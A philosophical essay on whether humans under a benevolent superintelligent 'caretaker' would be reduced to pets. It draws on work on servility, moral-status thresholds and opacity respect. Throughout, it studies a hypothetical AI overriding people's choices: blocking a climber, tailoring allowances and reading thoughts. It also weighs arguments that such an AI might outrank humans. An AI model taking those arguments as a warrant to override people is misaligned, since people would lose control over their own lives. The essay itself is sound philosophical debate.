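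The caretaker would be like a neighbour in that everyone would deal with it daily. But neighbours provoke envy partly because they are rivals, and the caretaker wouldn't want anyone's job or admirers. A translator whose clients have all switched to software is in a worse position, because a machine has taken over the role she valued herself for. Nozick's claim about standards also looks too strong. Someone who learns to swim at sixty knows that she can now cross the pool, and that is worth being pleased about even if others can do it faster.

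Chess programs outclass players without overruling them, so the survival of chess shows little about wardship. If a chessboard blocked every losing move, a player would win more games, but he could no longer take credit for them and would have no basis for confidence in his own play. People seem able to live with being outclassed, but that doesn't show they could live as well with such a board. The measured effects of receiving help are more direct evidence on that question than chess is.

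### Three servile characters

The philosopher Thomas Hill described a failure of self-respect that has nothing to do with ability. In *Servility and self-respect*, first published in 1973, Hill (1991) asks why servility should be a vice if servile people sacrifice only their own interests. He discusses three characters.

The Uncle Tom is a black man who is obsequious to white people and sees nothing amiss when they treat him unfairly. In Vasanthakumar's retelling, he saves his anger for other black people. The Self-Deprecator is so ashamed of his shortcomings that he puts up with mistreatment, even when it is unrelated to them. The Deferential Wife buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his job. Garnett's *Ghost-Written Lives* quotes Hill as saying that the wife tends not to form "her own interests, values, and ideals", and counts them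 as less important than her husband's when she does. She is happy, and proud to serve him.

According to Hill, all three are servile because they fail to appreciate their equal basic rights. The Uncle Tom doesn't realise that he has the same rights as a white man. The Self-Deprecator thinks that people must earn such rights and that he hasn't earned them. The Deferential Wife may not see that she is entitled to have her wishes count equally, or she may know it and care too little about it. In his later essay *Self-respect reconsidered*, Hill allows that people can also fail to respect themselves because they lack any special merit, without misunderstanding their rights. Self-respect based on merit is the counterpart of Darwall's appraisal respect, and lacking it is not servility.

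Each character could appear among the caretaker's wards. An Uncle Tom would believe that humans have fewer rights because they have lesser minds, and would be furious with anyone who complained about the machine. Whether he would be mistaken depends on whether a superior mind has higher moral status. A Self-Deprecator would compare his bad decisions with the caretaker's good ones and conclude that someone so often wrong has no right to object to anything. He is the most likely of the three to appear, since his comparison would be accurate. But his conclusion would not follow, because managing money badly, for example, is no reason to let someone else read his letters. A Deferential Wife would ask the caretaker what to wear, where to live and eventually what to want.

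These are faults in the ward, and having a caretaker doesn't automatically produce them. The climber who demands an explanation at the closed gate is a ward, but he isn't servile. An objector could reply that the arrangement would make servility likely. Vasanthakumar argues that people develop their sense of worth socially, and that oppression works more efficiently when its victims are servile. But the caretaker doesn't need people to be servile, because it can keep the gate closed whether or not they object, and it might prefer people who argue.

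Hill's account also presupposes the rights that the servile person overlooks. If the climber has a right to decide about his own risks, a ward who gives up that right without a thought may be servile. But if nobody has such a right against a far better judge, the same ward has understood his position correctly. Judging who is servile requires knowing what people are entitled to, so the objector cannot use servility to prove that the caretaker wrongs people.

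### Deferring to a better judge

People constantly defer to better judges, and they are usually right to. Garnett distinguishes this from deferring to another person's will. Suppose a patient's doctor recommends medicine X, but while she is out of the room he sees an email on her screen. It shows that she has a vendetta against him and wants him to take X because it will harm him, and that she believes medicine Y is best for his condition. If he trusts her expertise, he should take Y. His reason to follow her advice was her judgement about his health, not her wishes.

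The Deferential Wife treats her husband's wishes as reasons in themselves. If he had wanted different guests, she would have seen just as strong a reason to invite them. Garnett calls this disposition practical deference, which means treating the fact that someone else wants a thing, whatever it is, as an especially weighty reason to bring it about. He argues that practical deference reduces autonomy, but the concept also helps to identify servility. Following the caretaker's advice about a fever is no more servile than following a doctor's.

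Motive also matters to self-respect. In *Self-respect and the Stepford Wives*, McKinnon (1997) compares the footballer Eric Cantona with housewives who excel at washing up and baking cakes. Both succeed by their own standards, yet the wives seem to have less self-respect. McKinnon rejects the explanation that football is worthier than housework. She suggests that the wives serve their husbands mainly because they believe their husbands are worth more than they are. On her account, serving someone for that reason is subservient, even when love is also a motive.

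Together, Garnett's and McKinnon's points imply that deference to the caretaker becomes servile when a person obeys simply because the caretaker wills it, or because she believes that she counts for less. Her deference is not servile as long as she treats the caretaker's judgement as evidence about something she wants to know, and would stop following it if she learned that the evidence was bad.

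This condition is hard to apply to the caretaker case. A reliable and benevolent machine always wants what it judges to be best for people, so the doctor's two medicines are always the same. The sensible ward and the servile ward take the same pills and live in the same towns. After some years, a person might not know which she was. One sign would be whether she still had aims of her own for the caretaker to advise her about. Another would be whether she felt entitled to ask it for reasons.

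### Does "superhuman" concede too much?

The Self-Deprecator mistakenly treats ability as a measure of what people are owed, and the philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks ordinary talk about AI encourages something similar. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio defines superhuman AI as a system that outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), Vallor recounts asking him how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence becomes superhuman merely by solving problems faster. Vallor points out that Colossus, a British computer of the Second World War, already broke codes faster than people could, and argues that adding more tasks makes a system *more than human* only if a human being is "nothing more than a particularly versatile task-completion machine".

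She partly blames a change of goal. Researchers once defined artificial general intelligence as matching human minds, whereas OpenAI's charter defines it as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. She argues that once people measure intelligence by what markets will pay for, everything else about being human becomes irrelevant to the comparison. By this argument, an objector who begins by granting that the caretaker is a "vastly superior mind" has already accepted the ranking that makes people feel like pets.

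Vallor is right that superior performance doesn't make a machine a superior being. But she distinguishes humans from machines by consciousness and feeling, which is risky because later systems might have both, even if she is right that present ones have neither. The writer Nathan Schneider gives safer advice: "Don't premise our value on what we think makes us superior." The kind of self-respect Hill describes is compatible with this advice.

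The objector can also drop the word "superhuman" and keep the objection. The objection requires only that the caretaker have enough power and understanding to predict what people will do, judge the consequences better than they can, and stop them. A machine with no inner life could do all of that. The climber might find it even harder to accept being turned back by a machine that had never wanted to climb or do anything else.

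## Whether a superior intellect would have higher moral standing

A ward who believes that his caretaker matters more than he does may be servile, but his belief could also be correct. Most people think that a human being matters more than a dog, and they usually justify this by the human mind's ability to plan, reason and tell right from wrong. If a greater mind makes a being matter more, a superintelligence might rank above us as we rank above dogs, and the comparison with pets would be literally true.

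If a superior intellect did have higher moral standing than humans, that would support premise 2, that humans in its care have the status of pets, but it would weaken premise 3, that this status is a loss or a wrong. Hardly anyone thinks a well-kept dog has grounds for complaint about ranking below its owner.

A machine can outrank us only if it has moral status. Eric Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, assumes that an AI with no conscious experience would fall far short of being a person, and that one with the full human range of conscious capacities would be a person. Others think that agency without consciousness might be enough. If the caretaker had neither consciousness nor agency, it could run everyone's life without outranking anybody, just as traffic lights direct people without having moral status. The harder case is a caretaker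 that has everything personhood requires and a vastly better intellect.

### Equal standing from unequal abilities

People differ greatly in how well they reason, yet we say that they have equal standing. Rawls explains this with the idea of a range property, which a thing either has or lacks depending on whether it falls within a certain range. His example is being inside a circle. Points inside it lie at different distances from the centre, but all are equally inside it. For people, he proposes the property of having at least a minimum capacity for a sense of justice. Someone with a greater capacity, such as a gifted judge, has a useful talent but no extra basic rights.

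Suppose we could score the ability to understand reasons and act on them. The table shows invented scores for four beings and the moral status each would have under three rules for converting scores to status.

| | Score | Status in proportion to score | One threshold, at 50 | Two thresholds, at 50 and 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 5 | 5 | Partial | Lowest |
| Less able adult | 70 | 70 | Full | Middle |
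| Abler adult | 130 | 130 | Full | Middle |
| Superintelligence | 10,000 | 10,000 | Full | Highest |

The proportional rule makes one adult count for nearly twice as much as the other, which almost nobody accepts. The single threshold makes the two adults equal to each other and to the superintelligence. The rule with two thresholds also makes the adults equal but places the superintelligence above them. We therefore can't use human equality to decide which of these two rules is correct.

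In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar calls a threshold strong if no improvement beyond it ever changes moral status, and weak if moderate improvements don't change it but a very large one could. Language schools use weak thresholds when they sort students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish. Students of quite different ability can share the intermediate class, but some are too good for it.

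Rawls needs a strong threshold but doesn't prove that there is one. He asks why anyone would doubt that a range property could support equality, and blames theories that tell us to maximise something. If the aim is the greatest total satisfaction, people who get more satisfaction out of the same resources may end up with greater rights. Rawls's theory doesn't maximise anything, so it gives nobody a reason to look for differences above the minimum. He admits that "none of this is literally argument". (Ian Carter's idea of opacity respect, treating people as agents without letting their differing abilities count, is one attempt to supply the argument.)

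### Accountability as the threshold

Allen Buchanan defended a strong threshold in 2009, while discussing humans who had enhanced themselves through biotechnology. Powell observes in *The biomedical enhancement of moral status* that virtually everyone in the debate agrees that giving a dog the mind of a person would raise its moral status. Buchanan doubts that enhancement could similarly raise the moral status of a person.

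Buchanan's threshold is accountability for reasons, the capacity to give reasons, heed the reasons of others and answer for what one does. The climber has this capacity, so other people should argue with him rather than steer him, need a special justification for coercing him, and can blame him if he carelessly kicks a stone onto someone below. None of this applies to a goat on the same cliff. Buchanan cannot see how having more of the capacity could make a comparably important difference. People should still argue with a being that argued far better than the climber, and they could still blame it.

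Buchanan grants that superior beings might be more admirable than we are. In Darwall's terms, they would earn more appraisal respect but be entitled to the same recognition respect as everyone else.

### DeGrazia's post-persons

David DeGrazia answered Buchanan with a story set in 2145, when some humans have modified their genes so extensively that he calls them post-persons. They typically learn ten or twelve languages and remember their early childhoods clearly. They are impartial whenever morality requires it, and they regard weakness of will as a psychological disorder. They begin to debate whether ordinary persons, whom they find haphazard, have the same moral status as they do.

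DeGrazia is unsure whether post-persons would be right to rank themselves above persons, but he argues that they would have about as much justification as persons have for ranking themselves above animals. In his view, accountability comes in degrees, and a well-trained dog has some, since we can expect it to come when called and not to bite family friends. If a dog's accountability is so slight that we may give it a lower status, post-persons could say the same about ours.

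Wilson (2012), in *Persons, post-persons and thresholds*, points out that this comparison presupposes that Buchanan is wrong about the equality of all persons. Buchanan denies that dogs are even slightly accountable for reasons. Wilson also presents DeGrazia with a dilemma. If every increase in accountability raises a being's status, there are indefinitely many statuses, and some humans outrank others. If only a large increase does so, DeGrazia has to say where the next threshold is.

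In *Genetic Enhancement, Post-persons, and Moral Status* (2012), his reply to his commentators, DeGrazia concedes that Buchanan makes a decent case about dogs, but he finds it "somewhat arbitrary" to treat accountability as all that counts. He considers awareness of oneself over time and the capacity for symbolic thought equally plausible grounds for full status, and these come in various forms and degrees.

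Buchanan seems to be right that dogs differ from people in kind. A dog can learn from the consequences not to bite guests, but nobody can give it a reason not to, and it can't give one itself. This difference doesn't depend on how clever the people are. DeGrazia's post-persons are mostly better at things we already do badly, so it is hard to find a second difference in kind between them and us. But his example doesn't show that such a difference is impossible.

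### Statuses we could not describe

Agar thinks we should expect to be unable to describe a higher moral status. If that status depends on a mental capacity, those who lack the capacity can't fully understand it. He says that someone who really understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem can work through the main steps of the proof with pencil and paper. Similarly, anyone who really understood how post-persons reason would already be one of them, though perhaps a less intelligent one.

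Agar concedes that we would be just as unable to describe a higher moral status if none existed, so he adds an inductive argument. We already know of three statuses: rocks have none, sentient animals have some, and persons have more. Practical reasoning, like mathematics, can improve without limit, and Agar thinks there is probably a further status somewhere in the vast range beyond our own abilities. He considers this argument stronger than the usual one for intelligent life on other planets, which generalises from a single planet.

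The three cases, one of which is a status of zero, include only two increases in moral status, one where feeling begins and one where accountability begins. Two increases aren't enough to infer that there is a third. Each also came with a new capacity rather than more of an old one, so if the pattern continued, a mind that was merely much better than ours at reasoning would not have a higher status.

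Agar also recommends deferring to superior beings about moral status, provided that they are sincere. It seems absurd to him that 0.999 recurring equals 1, but he believes it because better mathematicians do. However, mathematicians gain nothing from that equation, whereas superior beings would have a stake in how their own status is ranked. Sincerity is not much protection against bias, since humans have also been sincere in their biased opinions about animals.

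Michael Hauskeller replied that talk of moral status is mostly shorthand for differences in capacity that seem morally relevant. A rock has no status because it can't feel or think, so nothing we do to it hurts it. On this view, anyone who claims a higher status for a superintelligence should be able to name a capacity that changes how others may treat it, and being quicker at algebra isn't obviously such a capacity.

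Gray (2020), in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de‑enhancer*, goes further and ties moral status to vulnerability. He argues that radically enhanced beings would have a *lower* status than we do, since they could control their pain and moods. This is hard to accept, because people born unable to feel pain don't matter less than other people. But Gray is right that anyone who expects superior beings to rank higher has to explain which of their advantages matters morally.

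### Sacrifice and "supreme opportunities"

Jeff McMahan, whose view Agar adopts, argues that inviolability comes in degrees, so a being could have a higher status than persons even if persons are already inviolable. It may be permissible to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear plant to stop the reactor from destroying a town. Suppose that we may sacrifice one innocent person to save ten thousand but not to save five. A being would have a higher status if it were wrong to sacrifice it even to save ten thousand of us.

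Such emergencies are rare, and Agar worries more about what he calls supreme opportunities, where a sacrifice would bring a great benefit rather than prevent a disaster. We don't perform lethal experiments on people, no matter how much medicine would gain, but we do perform them on rhesus monkeys. If the research leads to an expensive treatment for Parkinson's disease, no monkey gets it ahead of a human patient. Agar thinks post-persons might be entitled to use us in a similar way. He concludes we should not risk creating them, because we have no duty to bring such needy beings into existence.

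Agar's argument depends on why we may not experiment on people. One explanation is that people are capable of practical reasoning, in which case experimenting on them would still be wrong after superior beings arrived. Agar prefers the explanation that people have the highest status of anyone involved, because it fits our practice of feeding carrots to rabbits and using monkeys for human medicine. But neither carrots nor monkeys are capable of the practical reasoning he has in mind, so his examples support the first explanation equally well.

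Thomas Douglas defends the possibility of higher statuses but rejects Agar's conclusion. According to *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* (Terrill, 2021), Douglas expects radically enhanced beings to do entirely new things, not just familiar things better. These new abilities are a more promising basis for a higher status than the virtues of DeGrazia's post-persons, although Douglas would still need to show that they matter morally.

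Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, notices an inconsistency in Agar's forecast. Agar assumes that post-persons would treat us only as morality permits, but he bases his prediction of how we would fare on how humans treat animals, often immorally. Douglas adds that the value of post-persons' own lives might outweigh any harm to us. He imagines a world of animals without people, and a godlike observer who could add people at some harm to the animals. It isn't clear that adding them would be wrong, though the people judging this example belong to the group that benefited.

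In the caretaker case, nobody sacrifices humans. But if the caretaker had the higher status that Agar fears, our safety might depend on its kindness and no longer on a right against being used. That would bring us closer to the position of a pet.

### Mattering more and needing more

Shelly Kagan believes that there is a hierarchy of moral status. The Yale philosopher Harry Lloyd summarises the view as holding that a harm is worse when a human suffers it than when a dog or a cow suffers an equally severe one. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, explain that Kagan weights each interest by the status of whoever has it. If a human has a status of 1 and a dog has 0.2, a pain of strength 10 counts as 10 in the human and 2 in the dog. It would count as 50 in a being with a status of 5. Kagan thinks beings with a higher status than humans are possible because the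 capacities that give humans their status could reach superhuman degrees.

Lloyd argues that our intuitions support this hierarchy less than we might think. One difficulty is that in most familiar cases the human also has more at stake. DeGrazia describes four people and a dog in a lifeboat that will sink unless one of them goes overboard. He thinks it should be the dog, but perhaps only because the dog loses less by dying.

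Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two ways in which a digital mind might have stronger claims than a human. A super-patient has superhuman moral status, while a super-beneficiary is superhumanly efficient at getting well-being out of resources. A super-beneficiary could have a claim to more resources without having a higher status, just as a hospital patient with a worse wound can have a claim to more blood without ranking above the other patients. Shulman and Bostrom consider a case in which the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as many months of life.

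Equal moral status would not guarantee humans a large share of resources. DeGrazia tentatively favours abandoning levels of status and giving every sentient being's interests their due. No one would then outrank us, though we would no longer outrank dogs. But Douglas points out that enhanced beings would probably have more and stronger interests than we do, so we might lose as much to them as if they had higher status. For example, a caretaker that believed in strict equality could spend most of the world's electricity on digital minds.

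Schwitzgebel's *Superhuman Moral Standing* (2026) describes three ways a being might come to matter more than a human. The quantitative way is to have much more of something that already matters, such as happiness or rationality. He notes that we don't give extra consideration to mercurial people, who feel more joy and suffering than others. So a superhuman would need either so much more of such a quality that the difference became one of kind, or enough more to deserve greater weight in practice despite having the same formal status.

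A superintelligence might have qualitatively higher moral standing if it had some property that humans entirely lack and cannot imagine, as a sea turtle cannot imagine cryptocurrency. Schwitzgebel argues that anyone who thinks several different capacities give a being moral standing has no clear reason to believe that humans have all of them. He is right, so nobody can rule out a higher status. But the possibility alone is no reason to think that a particular machine outranks humans.

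The remaining way a superintelligence might have higher standing is by counting as more than one person. Schwitzgebel imagines an AI person that splits into a hundred copies and later merges again, and asks whether it should count as one person, a hundred or something in between. This may be the most practical of his problems, since people copy software all the time. If we counted a hundred, the copies together would have a far stronger claim than the climber, but so would a village of a hundred people, even though no villager has higher moral standing than he does.

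### Who sets the threshold

Humans have set a threshold for moral status that includes nearly all of them and excludes nearly everything else. DeGrazia imagines post-persons remarking on "the usual narcissism and lack of imagination". Gray reports a more precise version of this criticism from the philosopher Stan Husi. On the threshold view, a person's status would fall sharply if their rationality fell far enough, but no increase in rationality would raise it. Husi finds this asymmetry too implausible to take seriously.

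Such asymmetries are fairly common, though. A court may refuse to enforce a contract against someone who was too confused to understand it. But a contract binds everyone who understands it well enough, and it binds a professor of contract law no more tightly than the rest. The ability only has to be sufficient for the practice. If full moral status depends on being able to give and answer reasons, we should expect a threshold, whoever benefits from it.

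Self-interest distorts both sides of the argument. Douglas rightly warns that our wish not to have superiors is no evidence that we couldn't have any, but a superior being's wish to have inferiors wouldn't be evidence that we are inferior either.

A superintelligence would have its own reason to draw a line roughly where Buchanan does, because it could only train or restrain some beings, while others could understand its reasons and object to them. However slow the climber seemed to it, he could ask why the gate was closed, follow the answer and reply that he had brought a helmet. The superintelligence might also find a higher line useful, for example when deciding who could safely run a reactor. But that line would work like a pilot's licence, and we don't think that lacking one lowers a person's moral standing or makes it acceptable to subject them to lethal experiments.

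A superintelligence might also consider that if a sufficiently superior mind is permitted to use lesser ones, a still greater mind could later apply the same principle to it. This reason is partly self-interested, and it would not persuade a machine that was certain it would never be surpassed.

Terrill argues that anyone who believes in a maximum status must rank post-persons above ordinary persons, because if post-persons hold full status and that is the maximum, ordinary persons must fall to partial status. But he defines post-persons as having a higher status than ours, so the demotion is part of his definition. Without that definition, their arrival need not lower anyone's status, just as a point inside Rawls's circle stays inside when someone marks another point nearer the centre.

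### People with severe cognitive disabilities

A threshold that protects humans from a superintelligence may leave some humans unprotected. A person with a profound intellectual disability who will never follow an argument or understand a promise doesn't meet Buchanan's condition, yet Schwitzgebel notes that most philosophers think such people deserve no less moral regard than ordinary adults.

Rawls treats the capacity for a sense of justice as sufficient for equal justice and leaves open whether it is necessary, so he avoids saying that a person without it lacks equal standing. He adds that withholding justice from such people would be unwise because the risk to just institutions would be too great. This argument protects them for the sake of other people. He admits that those who permanently lack the capacity "may present a difficulty", but does not discuss it further.

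Kagan makes status depend partly on what Lloyd calls modal capacities, roughly the capacities an individual could have had. For example, a woman who cannot reason could have been able to if her brain had developed differently. Lloyd thinks the most natural justification for this idea faces important challenges. One worry about any such view is which possibilities should count, since a sufficiently clever surgeon might be able to give a sheep the capacities of a person.

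Another proposal, which Schwitzgebel mentions, is that a person has full moral status because she belongs to humanity. If this means that every individual shares the status normal for its kind, a superintelligence could use the same argument to claim a higher status than ours for every member of its own kind, including a faulty one no cleverer than a human. If it means that humans owe special regard to one another as members of a community, it protects her among humans but places no obligation on the superintelligence.

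All these proposals have problems, but the judgement they are meant to explain is more secure than any of them. If the woman has full moral status, ordinary intelligence isn't necessary for it. Anyone who says a superintelligence outranks us because it is more intelligent has to explain why a large difference in intellect lowers our status but not hers. An appeal to an unknown capacity would avoid this difficulty, but it would no longer be an argument from intellect.

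### Equal standing in an unequal relationship

Carers may decide what a woman in their care eats, where she lives and which doctor she sees, although her moral status is the same as theirs. Parents make the same decisions for small children. DeGrazia observes that paternalism raises no serious problem when he keeps his young daughter from drinking alcohol or drags his dog to the vet, because neither has a developed capacity to make such decisions. Most people think the dog has a lower moral status than he does and the daughter has the same status, so his authority over them doesn't come from having a higher status.

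Likewise, if the caretaker had a higher moral status, it might be entitled to the last place in a lifeboat. It would not follow that it could decide whether the climber may climb, because that decision concerns his life and his risks, not the caretaker's own claims. Showing that the two have equal status would not by itself establish that he should be allowed to climb.

Buchanan saw that moral equality might be compatible with a great deal of inequality. Gray describes Buchanan's comparison with card games, in which bridge players may leave out people who can only manage Go Fish, a children's game, without thinking that they matter less. Buchanan also feared that enhanced people might treat the rest of us paternalistically, as we treat people with severe disabilities. He later suggested, more hopefully, that beings who were really morally better than us would understand our attachment to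 running our own lives and would hold back from interfering.

The objector therefore has no good argument from the caretaker's intellect to the conclusion that humans would have the moral status of pets, so premise 2 has to be about social status, the position people would hold in relation to the caretaker. Equal moral status lets people complain about that position, because the climber, unlike the dog, can demand a justification from whoever runs his life. But it doesn't show that the position is degrading. DeGrazia's daughter has the same moral status as her father, and he doesn't degrade her by taking away the wine.

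## Being fully legible to a superior mind

Rawls lacked an argument for ignoring people's differences above a threshold, and the political philosopher Ian Carter tried to supply one in *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011). Carter's argument bears on wardship because it concerns what others may do with their knowledge of us. A superintelligence might know exactly how good the climber's judgement is. If Carter is right, it could wrong the climber by acting on that knowledge, even if the knowledge is accurate and the action is kind.

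### Carter's argument

In a 1962 essay, the philosopher Bernard Williams described a dilemma for anyone who says that people are equal. If they mean equally strong, clever or good, the claim is false. If they mean only that everyone is human, the claim is true but seems too slight to support any demand about how to treat people. Bennett (2018), in *Intrusive Intervention and Opacity Respect*, describes Carter's version of the problem. Respect in proportion to ability would be unequal, but someone who stops looking for an ability that earns respect can no longer explain what makes people equal.

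Carter follows Rawls in appealing to a range property, in this case having enough of the abilities that make someone an agent. He thinks Rawls left two gaps. Rawls doesn't explain why having enough rationality should matter more than how much of it a person has. And if people deserve respect because they are rational, more rational people still seem to have a claim to better treatment, even when everyone is rational enough.

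Carter closes both gaps with an account of respect. To respect someone as a person, he argues, we must practise "evaluative abstinence", which means treating her without looking inside her to grade her capacities for rational thought, for evaluative judgement and for understanding her place in the world. Someone who treats people this way considers only whether they fall within the range, and in that way they are equal. Respect excludes the greater rationality of some of them as a reason to treat them better.

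Carter thinks we should abstain from assessing how well people think because of their dignity in the sense of bearing, an idea he develops from Kolnai. His argument would be circular if the reason were that people are equal. As *Politics, Big Data and Opacity Respect* (2020) explains his view, everyone has an interest in being able to cover up parts of themselves and so keep some outward dignity. That is hard to do in front of someone who insists on assessing you this way.

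Carter applies the idea mainly to how a state treats its citizens, where it rules out several kinds of equality that egalitarians have wanted. For example, a state that tried to give everybody the same chance of a happy life would have to find out who was bad at making choices and compensate them for it.

### Knowing and acting

People can't decide to stop knowing what they know, so they couldn't obey a duty of ignorance. Carter, whom Bennett quotes, answers that when we perceive differences in people's abilities as agents, we should "refuse to let such perceptions count" among our reasons for how we treat them. Bennett compares this to Joseph Raz's account of authority. When a father with the authority to do so tells his daughter to do the dishes, his instruction removes her reasons for doing something else from consideration, rather than outweighing them. Bennett also compares opacity respect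 to tact, which people need only when they know something or could easily find it out.

A mind that saw everything could therefore still show opacity respect, much as an election official who knows which voters are fools still counts every vote once. A machine might even be better at this than a person, because it could hand a decision to a copy of itself that had never seen the data. (People would have trouble checking that it had.)

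Bennett first writes as though inquiring into someone's faults and using the results both violate respect, but later allows that gathering the knowledge might be permissible and that only acting on it is wrong. The later position is closer to Carter's answer, and a caretaker could comply with it.

Bennett writes about compulsory drugs for dangerous repeat offenders. He would let the state treat someone who refused an easy cure for a deadly infectious disease, so he doesn't think that force or intrusion into the body explains what is wrong with compulsory drugging. The state treats that carrier because she endangers others, and it need not judge how well she thinks. It would drug the offender because experts had found a fault in his mind. When the caretaker treats the woman who would refuse out of a mistaken fear, it also acts because of a fault in her thinking, even if she gets the same injection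 as the carrier. Bennett leaves open whether disaster could ever justify such treatment, and claims only that it would involve a moral loss. The wardship objector makes the same modest claim about wardship.

### Two people and an allowance

Suppose the caretaker gives everyone food, housing and medicine, plus 900 a month to spend as they like. Nadia always has some left at the end of the month. Owen usually loses his on bets within ten days, and then can't afford the train to see his daughter. The caretaker can foresee all of this.

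| Policy | Nadia | Owen | Does the caretaker's view of their judgement decide what they get? | Does Owen see his daughter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for both | 900 on the first | 900 on the first | No | Seldom |
| Fitted to each | 900 on the first | 30 a day, with betting sites blocked | Yes | Yes |
| Open choice | Chooses 900 on the first | May choose 30 a day and a block | No | Only if he chooses the block |

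The fitted policy is best for Owen and leaves Nadia no worse off, but it breaks Carter's rule. If Owen asks why Nadia gets her money all at once, the honest answer is that the caretaker trusts her with it and doesn't trust him. The caretaker's affection for Owen makes no difference, because the rule limits which facts may serve as reasons, whatever the motive.

Under the open choice, the caretaker would treat Owen differently because he asked, and he could ask without anyone having graded him. The caretaker might know that he won't ask. If it therefore put the block at the top of Owen's screen and at the bottom of Nadia's, it would again be acting on its assessment, though more gently.

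Some help avoids the problem. The caretaker could give a free train ticket to anybody whose account was empty, because an account can be empty for reasons other than poor judgement. It could also read Owen's blood sugar and send him insulin, since diabetes doesn't make him a worse agent. Carter's rule allows a great deal of personal care, but it forbids care that treats one competent adult as less fit to decide than another.

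This gives the objector something that premise 2 lacked, a feature of the caretaker case beyond dependence. A caretaker that fits its restrictions to each person's weaknesses differs from a pilot, who doesn't work out which passengers are sensible before deciding how to fly them, and from an engineer, who supplies the same water to careful and reckless people.

However, Nadia does well under all three policies, so the opacity rule makes only Owen worse off, even though it is supposed to respect him. A welfarist can fairly ask whether he would rather have his outward dignity or see his daughter. If he says he would rather see her, the caretaker can offer him the block, but he may refuse it even though he wants the visits.

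### Prediction in politics and psychology

*Politics, Big Data and Opacity Respect*, a chapter in a book on data and democracy, applies Carter's idea to existing institutions. It grants that algorithms trained on large amounts of data could help with problems such as falling voter turnout, but argues that governments and other political actors have a special reason not to use them to "look inside" us, because citizens' equality depends on that restraint.

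This argument clearly applies to frightening advertisements aimed at voters whom a program has marked as anxious. A harder case is a turnout campaign that sends extra reminders only to people whom a program has marked as disorganised. That campaign is well meant and probably useful, but it sorts citizens by how well they run their lives. Sending everyone the same reminders would avoid the sorting but annoy many people who don't need them.

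The accuracy of such programs varies greatly with the task. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million choices that some 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than the specialised cognitive models in the comparison. Predicting how one person will differ from others proved harder. The same year, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues gave language models long records of individual Americans' survey answers and used the models to predict those people's answers in 19 new studies. The correlation between a model's answers and the person's own averaged about 0.2, which would account for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people.

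Stronger models have appeared since, so these results are a poor guide to what later ones can do. With predictions as weak as those of 2025, fitted care would often restrict the wrong people, and Nadia might get her own money at 30 a day. Better prediction would remove that complaint but not Carter's, which doesn't depend on the predictions being wrong.

### Whether being seen through is an indignity

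People might mind being seen even if the caretaker never acted on what it saw. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote about exposure in response to the American press reporting every detail of President Clinton's sexual encounters with Monica Lewinsky. D'Arcy, in a review of Nagel's *Concealment and Exposure*, quotes him on "the sheer chaotic, tropical luxuriance of the inner life". Nagel thinks that people couldn't deal with one another if all of this were on show. Each person presents a public self that is partly made up but controlled well enough for them to identify with it, and others tactfully ignore any of the inner life that shows through. This isn't dishonest, because everyone knows the convention.

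Nagel gives two reasons for keeping the boundary. Without it, private thoughts would spill into public life and cause quarrels and hurt feelings, and the public would start to supervise what people think. The worry about quarrels hardly applies to the caretaker, who wouldn't take offence at Owen's envy or repeat it to his neighbours. Many people have also lived contentedly believing that someone sees everything. Anglicans have for centuries prayed to a God to whom "all hearts are open, all desires known", and they mostly seem to find it a comfort.

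The worry about supervision applies better. Many people at the top of a cliff briefly imagine jumping without intending to do it. If the caretaker locked the gate whenever somebody had that thought, walkers would try not to have it. People whose thoughts have consequences have to manage them, much as they manage what they say in front of the police. But the caretaker would do this damage by acting on the thoughts. If people knew that it read their thoughts and did nothing, their minds could wander as freely as before.

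The voyeur is a harder case for the caretaker's defender. *To See and Be Seen* (2018), an article on criminal law, treats voyeurism and indecent exposure as complementary offences, because a voyeur views someone's private activities without her consent and an exhibitionist forces her to view his. The article cites Nagel for the view that we owe one another restraint about private and intimate spaces. Most people think a voyeur wrongs the woman he watches even if nobody ever discovers him and he does nothing further with what he sees. By analogy, the caretaker could wrong people just by looking at them.

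The analogy is imperfect because the voyeur looks for his own pleasure, against the interests of the woman he watches. A hospital scanner shows more of a patient's body than a voyeur sees, yet few patients feel degraded by it. The caretaker is somewhere between the two. It has no prurient interest, but it understands what it sees, which a scanner does not, and it reveals nothing comparable about itself, as a friend would. The restraint Nagel describes is mutual, but people could offer the caretaker none in return because they couldn't see into its mind.

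Being seen through therefore seems at most a mild indignity when it has no consequences. It becomes more serious when it makes a person's own account of himself pointless. Suppose the climber says at the gate that he isn't afraid, and the caretaker can tell he is terrified. The caretaker could respond to what he said by asking about the route and the weather. If it responded to his pulse instead, nothing he chose to say could affect the conversation, and he would lose the public self that Nagel thinks people need.

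### What opacity leaves out

Some critics think that evaluative abstinence merely hides inequality, because politely ignoring people's differences doesn't make them equal. Carter (2021), in *Basic Equality Revisited*, replies that attending to a range property doesn't mean denying the varying abilities beneath it. Similarly, a football referee who counts a slow shot and a fast shot equally as goals isn't hiding the difference in speed.

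This answers the charge of pretence well, but it doesn't show that we should have such a practice. People agree to count goals equally because that makes the game better. For persons, the case for the practice depends on whether the interest in outward dignity is strong enough, and for Owen that interest seems to compete sometimes with others he cares about more. Bennett avoids the difficulty by assuming that relating to one another as equals is valuable and asking what it requires.

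The philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni values opacity for a different reason. Galeotti (2018), in *How We Are Morally Equal*, explains that Sangiovanni sees the central wrong in treating people as inferiors as social cruelty, which exploits their vulnerability to attack their sense of self. On his view, exposure makes people vulnerable, so respect means keeping a distance and letting them present themselves. Galeotti compares keeping this distance to a commitment made in advance against temptation. This defence of opacity is therefore a weak objection to the caretaker, which feels no temptation to be cruel. Carter's version suits the objector better because it does not depend on the watcher being cruel.

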